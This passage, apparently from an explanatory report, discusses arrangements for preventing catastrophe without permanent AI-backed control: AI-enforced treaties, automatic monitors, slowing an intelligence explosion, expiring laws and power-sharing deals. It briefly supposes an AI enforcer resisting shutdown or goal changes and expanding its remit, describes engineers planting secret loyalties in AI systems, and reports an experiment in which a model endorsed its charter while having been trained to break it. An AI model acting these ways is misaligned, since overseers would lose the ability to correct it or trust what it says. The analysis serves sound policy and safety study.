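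Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the problem first, for instance by tracking AI's share of economic output and of major company decisions. Governments could require human oversight of important decisions, limit what AI systems may own, or tax AI profits to support people. People could also have AI delegates to represent their interests in decisions made too fast for them to take part. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit cuts into profits, the more companies will try to evade it, and countries with strict limits may fall behind those without them. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

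Some remedies also create a new dependence. A tax on AI profits could fund a comfortable income for every citizen, but citizens would then rely on the state for their living at a time when it no longer needed them for revenue.

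## Ways to prevent destruction without permanent control

Spreading power out gives little protection against a weapon that one person could build. Bostrom's strongest remedy, worldwide policing under a global authority, would protect people better but might never end. Several writers have looked for a middle option that would prevent a catastrophe but let later generations change their values and the arrangement itself.

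### A minimal enforcer

One idea is a single power that guarantees security and otherwise leaves people alone, like the machine Bostrom describes. Bostrom warns against assuming that it would have the usual faults of large bureaucracies, such as rigidity and a tendency to expand their own powers. Under such a machine, people could found religions, hold elections and change their minds about everything except a few rules.

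Even if the enforcer's only job were to stop everyone from building a certain weapon, it would need enough power to detect every attempt and defeat any government that resisted. It could also use that power for other purposes.

The arrangement could become entrenched in the same ways as a permanent rule against lock-in. People might be unable to correct its mistakes, or somebody might gain control of it. It would also need much of the surveillance technology that could keep a tyranny in power.

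### Treaties enforced by machines

No higher authority can make two great powers keep a promise, but MacAskill suggests they might rely on AI to enforce a treaty. Forethought expects some such treaties to appeal to both sides because they would avoid the waste of war, and notes that they need not last indefinitely.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers several ways to enforce such a deal. The two powers could grow at the same pace, so that neither can win with a single violation and each can punish small ones. Cold War treaties relied on a similar balance. Satellites and inspectors checked missile numbers, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that both sides stayed vulnerable. Each power could also install AI that retaliates in proportion to any violation, or that damages its own country if its leaders cheat.

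In the most ambitious option, the United States and China would jointly create an impartial military force, controlled by AI systems bound to uphold the treaty. A world police force has never been feasible, partly because any force strong enough to do the job would be a prime target for capture. Forethought suggests that this risk might matter less with AI, because the two sides could design the AI systems together to be tamper-proof and easy to verify.

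That would move much of the struggle to the design stage. Each side's engineers would have a strong motive to build in a secret loyalty to their own side, and nobody yet knows how to rule one out. If the enforcer worked, it would preserve two different systems, but it might also hold both countries to a bargain neither still wanted. The treaty would need a way for the parties to release themselves from it, and those parties would have to include more people than the two leaders who signed it.

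### Defence and mutual monitoring

Some technologies, such as vaccines, protect people without giving anyone control over them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, advocates developing such technologies faster, a strategy he calls d/acc. The *d* stands for several things, chiefly defence and decentralisation, and *acc* stands for acceleration.

Making computers secure may depend more on adopting known techniques than on inventing new ones. Peterson and colleagues say that most of the techniques have existed since the 1960s and 1970s. Companies don't use them because a software industry worth trillions of dollars is already built on insecure foundations. A small company can also rely on hackers to prefer bigger targets, and by the time it is big, it can afford to manage its weaknesses without fixing them. Peterson and colleagues would introduce secure systems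 gradually inside existing ones, as cities require owners to reinforce old buildings against earthquakes when they renovate. They consider the American electricity grid the most urgent case, since estimates of the damage from a cyberattack on it run as high as $1 trillion.

Defence may not be possible against every threat. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) uses "recipe for ruin" for a simple, inexpensive procedure that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Some of these recipes may be "dominant", meaning extremely difficult to defend against, no matter what else exists. If there were an easy way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, the only protection would probably be to suppress the research leading to it. Nielsen thinks this example implausible but takes seriously the possibility of self-replicating machines that are easy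 to make and hard to stop.

Peterson and colleagues propose an "active shield" against such machines, a network of devices that would detect an attack and respond to it. They compare three ways to monitor for attacks. A government could watch everyone, which tends to lead to abuse. Citizens could also watch the government, which would limit abuse but destroy privacy. The third option, which they prefer, is for automatic monitors to watch everything and reveal nothing to any human unless they detect something on a list agreed in advance. The monitors would also watch one another and physically stop any that malfunctioned.

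An early experiment with the third method was ThinThread, a system started by William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency. It automatically encrypted data about individuals, and analysts could decrypt the data only if a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled ThinThread shortly before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked these protections.

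The active shield could also become a means of permanent control if a later government removed the limits and kept the monitors. An open design and simultaneous deployment would reduce the need to trust any one institution, but Peterson and colleagues also say that the finished shield would have an effective monopoly of force. It would therefore have one of the main powers of a singleton, even with its parts spread across the world. Purely defensive technology carries a different risk, because if nobody could take territory, the first division of territory might last forever.

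### A slower intelligence explosion

Slowing down an intelligence explosion would give people more time to make each irreversible choice it forced on them. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests that the leaders of both the United States and China would probably want this if the explosion were very fast, since they are already at the top and might lose that position if the economy doubled every six months.

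An agreement between two countries to go slowly is hard to keep because each could gain by secretly going faster. Suppose that every year in which both go slowly is worth 10 to each of them. A country that breaks the agreement gets 30 that year, but the other then finds out, and each later year of racing is worth only 4. Over ten years, keeping the agreement is worth 100, compared with 66 for breaking it at once, but over three years breaking it is worth more, at 38 compared with 30. Cooperation is therefore easier if both countries expect a long future together and no single year of cheating can decide the contest. MacAskill is fairly hopeful because he thinks spies would soon discover a secret sprint, but a year might be long enough to win an intelligence explosion outright.

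Limits on physical things would be easiest to check. Countries could agree to cap the number of chips or power stations they build each year. Software improvements are harder to observe, so MacAskill suggests human involvement in major decisions and safety tests for any AI that helps to develop AI. Pooling different companies' computers would quickly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs, so governments could also refrain from doing that.

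A country with a large lead could slow down alone, but it could also use that lead to dominate everyone else. MacAskill recognises this danger, so he would want the leader to be a country that spreads power among several companies, a coalition of democracies that balance one another, or a project open to the whole world.

In January 2026 he also proposed planning a pause in advance. Once a panel of experts judged that an intelligence explosion was beginning, the United States would stop frontier AI development for a month and host a convention to draft treaties on new weapons, space and the rights of digital minds. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. The pause would use up about a third of the current three-month lead over China's best open-weight model. A month is very little time to settle these questions, though the convention could extend the pause. The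 convention is meant to keep the future open, but the United States would probably make the final decisions, so the results might mostly reflect American preferences.

### Rules for space

MacAskill thinks the default rule for resources in space is currently "seizers keepers", which could make a temporary lead in technology permanent. He would rather delay large-scale settlement, or at least require international approval for it.

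Rules limiting the use of space resources might be fairly easy to pass now, because hardly anyone expects them to matter soon. A new treaty could bar anyone from claiming resources outside the solar system without international agreement. Other limits could take effect only once the space economy reached 1 per cent the size of Earth's. But governments that think a rule is irrelevant have little reason to design it well or to feel bound by it later.

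The United States may soon be able to ignore such rules. In a discussion that Forethought's *ForeWord* introduced in November 2026, Tom Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, explain why SpaceX could give the country around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They also consider whether the United States could lock its rivals out of space, and how those rivals might respond with jamming, lasers or attacks on launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build this capability but not use it.

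A rule that delays space settlement is safer than one that allocates the stars, because people can repeal a delay but may be unable to remove settlers. But a delay also needs an enforcer. The enforcer would probably have most of the rockets, and it would be in the best position to settle first when the delay ended.

### Commitments that expire

AI could enforce a law forever, so MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people renew them, perhaps every 20 years. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living.

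Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, is a successful example of starting with interim agreements. Its members began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 also provided for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew how valuable the continent's resources would be.

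Fixed expiry dates may work poorly for laws during an intelligence explosion. If technology advanced ten times as fast as usual, a 20-year law would stay in force through 200 years' worth of change. MacAskill therefore suggests that a law could instead expire after the world's computers had done a certain amount of work. Under this rule, a law meant to last for decades might expire before a human parliament had time to debate it.

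Expiry dates work well for decisions that people may want to reverse, such as the first rules on AI rights, but badly for protections that must never lapse. If a ban comes up for renewal every 20 years and has a 90 per cent chance of being renewed each time, it has a 59 per cent chance of surviving five renewals, or a century, and about a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving 50 renewals, or a thousand years.

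A law can also outlast its expiry date. Officials whose jobs depend on the law will usually argue for renewing it, and a government that has used it to silence its critics may face little opposition to renewal.

### A long reflection, and deals that cannot wait

The "long reflection" is Ord's name for a period in which humanity, having made itself reasonably safe, would think carefully about what it wants before doing anything irreversible. This would preserve the chance to discover moral mistakes. The period might last for centuries, and people could carry on with their lives during it.

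AI could help people reflect. MacAskill would like some AI systems to be uncertain about morality and to care about whatever turns out to be good. He argues that a system with a slightly wrong method of moral reasoning may correct its mistakes, whereas one with a slightly wrong moral view is more likely to try to preserve that view. But he doubts companies will build the kind he would like, because companies want predictable products that avoid controversy.

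Somebody would also have to prevent irreversible steps during a long reflection, including the departure of settlers who didn't want to wait. These guardians would probably have a large say in when the reflection ended, and they could keep extending it by raising new questions. A long reflection could therefore become a permanent government, even if the guardians had promised it would be temporary.

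Waiting can also rule out some agreements. According to Forethought's paper on early agreements, some deals are possible only while both sides are uncertain, just as nobody can insure a house after it has burnt down. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise gives agreements to share power as an example of what must be arranged beforehand.

In Forethought's example, the United States and China each have an even chance of dominating the future. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each country cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets, so it values going from 1 unit to 100 as much as going from 100 to 10,000. Each would therefore value the gamble only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, and both would much prefer an agreement to take 5,000 each. If the stronger side's chance of winning is *p*, it will accept any guaranteed amount above 10,000ᵖ.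 The table extends the example to other odds.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the weaker side would accept | Units left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 | 8,990 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

When the stronger side's chance of winning is above about 92 per cent, it refuses an equal split, and when it is certain to win, it has no reason to bargain at all. If the world put off every large agreement until it had finished reflecting, one power might therefore already own everything by then. This seems a good reason to exempt agreements that share power from the delay, since they leave more people able to reflect afterwards.

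Early deals can still go badly for people who don't understand them. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests limiting how much anyone can sign away, perhaps to a tenth of their future resources, and cancelling deals that a trusted later AI judges to have been unwise when people made them.

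### A worked example: banning one weapon

Suppose a small laboratory could build a self-replicating weapon that could end civilisation, and ten governments, including all the major powers, agree to ban it. They jointly build an AI system to enforce the ban.

The system could monitor laboratories automatically and alert human inspectors only when it found signs of the weapon. It would have to be extremely accurate. Checking 100,000 laboratories once a day would mean 36.5 million checks a year. At one false alarm per 100,000 checks, inspectors would be sent into innocent laboratories 365 times a year. Lowering the rate to one per 10 million would reduce that to about four. To guard against tampering by others, each government could run its own copy of the system on the same data and call for a human inspection whenever the copies disagreed. This would not reveal a flaw that all the copies shared.

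An actual draft treaty against superintelligence, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, raises similar questions. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty's notes point out that nuclear weapons are controlled under separate treaties, one of which set up the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would be sensible for the ten governments, too, to keep the inspectors separate from whoever writes the rules.

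Requiring all ten governments to agree to any amendment makes both good and bad amendments difficult. Suppose each government independently has a 90 per cent chance of supporting a good amendment and a 30 per cent chance of supporting a bad one. If all ten must agree, a good amendment passes only 35 per cent of the time. If seven are enough, it passes 99 per cent of the time, but a bad one passes about 1 per cent of the time. With one bad proposal a year, at least one would probably pass within a century. The governments could reduce this risk by letting seven members narrow the enforcer's powers but requiring all ten to widen them. However, they would then be slow to ban a newly discovered weapon, and the delay might be fatal.

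If the whole treaty lapses after 20 years, the weapon becomes legal on a known date. Forethought warns that countries might race for a stronger bargaining position as an agreement nears its end, and that the agreement might then unravel. A better design would give the ban no end date but make the enforcer's powers lapse unless the members renewed them. Renewal talks could begin five years before the powers were due to lapse, and ordinary human inspections could continue if the talks failed.

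This works only if the enforcer lets people switch it off. An AI whose sole goal was to prevent the weapon might resist being switched off or having its goals changed. The enforcer would need what MacAskill calls corrigibility, which means accepting interference from certain humans. Those humans would then be obvious targets for bribery and threats.

An enforcer might widen its remit without any desire for power. If its goal is to prevent a weapon, it has a reason to control the research that could lead to the weapon, then the computers that could do the research, and eventually the teaching of the relevant science. The draft treaty against superintelligence from *If Anyone Builds It* already extends to research, and a note to its Article IX suggests exploring whether deliberately trying to develop superintelligence at humanity's expense could count as a crime against humanity. A narrower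 instruction, such as "destroy devices of this design", would leave less room for expansion but would miss a weapon with a slightly different design.

Any mechanism that can restrain the enforcer could also protect a government that is breaking the treaty. If each member could switch the enforcer off alone, a government that was cheating would do so, but if the members had no way to switch it off, no one would control it. For a treaty with ten members, letting any seven switch it off together is a reasonable compromise, as long as the enforcer cannot intimidate four members and a cheating government cannot recruit six allies.

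### Laws and company rules in 2026

No government has adopted anything as ambitious as these arrangements, but some American proposals contain parts of them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. That provision comes closest to a legal power to slow an intelligence explosion, but most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and it would bind only the United States.

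None of the three is law. Earlier proposals included an AI "kill switch" and a ban on superintelligence, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in September that senators did not expect those to move forward (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

According to IFP, a think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Building that capacity is a smaller commitment than slowing research down, because the government can decide later whether to use it. IFP recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

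Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, instructs them not to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published principles that April opposing the concentration of power in a few companies.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a description of how its models should behave, lists preventing serious harm among the company's goals. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue this aim autonomously. Because OpenAI values human autonomy, the models should follow a chain of command. This guards against an AI that appoints itself humanity's protector, but it gives great authority to whoever is at the top of the chain. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the *Model Spec*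 around five values, including human agency, but models must still work within boundaries that OpenAI sets.

These texts state what the companies intend, but they are not evidence that the models will comply. In the experiments by Baines and colleagues, a model still endorsed its charter after a little extra training had taught it to break the charter in practice. It would be useful for outsiders to test models after every round of training by asking them to help with a simulated coup, including in the developer's name. The companies can also amend their rules. A rule against helping Anthropic seize power would offer much less protection if Anthropic could remove it and retrain the model without anyone else's consent.

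### Criticism from both sides

Some critics think most of these arrangements are too weak. If Anyone Builds It advises against starting with smaller steps that only keep open the option of halting AI research later, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. Nielsen's dominant recipes pose a similar problem for defensive technology, since a society that relied on vaccines and secure software could still be destroyed by a single discovery.

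A commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026) objects that a deal between the United States and China would still leave too many rival powers as people spread into space. The commenter would prefer the two countries to build one superintelligence together and align it with "the good". This might prevent wars between them, but they would have to agree on what the good is, or at least on how to find out, before the machine took over.

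Other critics fear that temporary power would become permanent. The idea of lock-in escape velocity in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* applies to an emergency authority, whose leaders could use their first ten years in power to secure another twenty. An expiry date would not stop them if they controlled the machines meant to enforce it.

Whether an enforcer is worth the risk depends on how much it reduces the chance of a permanent catastrophe and how likely it is to become a permanent tyranny. Suppose the chance of catastrophe without an enforcer is 10 per cent. An enforcer that cut this to 2 per cent, but had a 5 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny, would bring the combined risk to about 7 per cent. If its chance of becoming a tyranny were 10 per cent, the combined risk would be about 12 per cent, and the world would be safer without it. This calculation treats the two outcomes as equally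 bad, and nobody knows the real probabilities.

An enforcer could also be too weak to prevent destruction but strong enough to suppress dissent. A surveillance system might miss the secret weapons laboratory it was designed to find and still be very good at finding dissidents, because people who build secret weapons go to great lengths to hide them, while people who oppose a government usually want to be heard.
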